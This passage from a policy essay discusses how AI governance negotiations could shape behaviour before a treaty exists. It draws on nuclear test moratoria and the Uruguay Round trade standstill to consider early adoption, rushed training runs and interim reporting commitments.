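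An AI negotiation could have the same effect. Once delegates had a draft on incident reporting, a government could ask its companies to use the draft's definitions, and companies that expected the rule might build reporting systems early. This would work best for measures that cost little or that a government already wants. Coastal states gained fish by acting early, but a government that limited its own AI developers before a treaty required it might lose ground to rivals.

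Talks can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. The nuclear powers rushed to carry out many tests in 1958 before their moratorium began. France carried out six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, while the Comprehensive Test Ban was under negotiation, and China held its last test in July 1996, less than two months before the General Assembly adopted the treaty. Negotiations over a cap on AI training runs would give developers a similar reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

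A negotiating mandate can include a temporary promise that applies while the talks continue. When governments opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks in 1986, they agreed to a "standstill", a promise not to introduce new trade restrictions that broke existing rules during the talks. They also set up a body to watch for breaches, though it could not punish them. An AI mandate could ask governments not to allow training runs above a stated size until the talks ended or a fixed date passed. The United States would probably reject that now. A weaker version, in which governments told each other about such runs during the talks, would be easier to accept and would let delegates test a reporting clause before adopting it.
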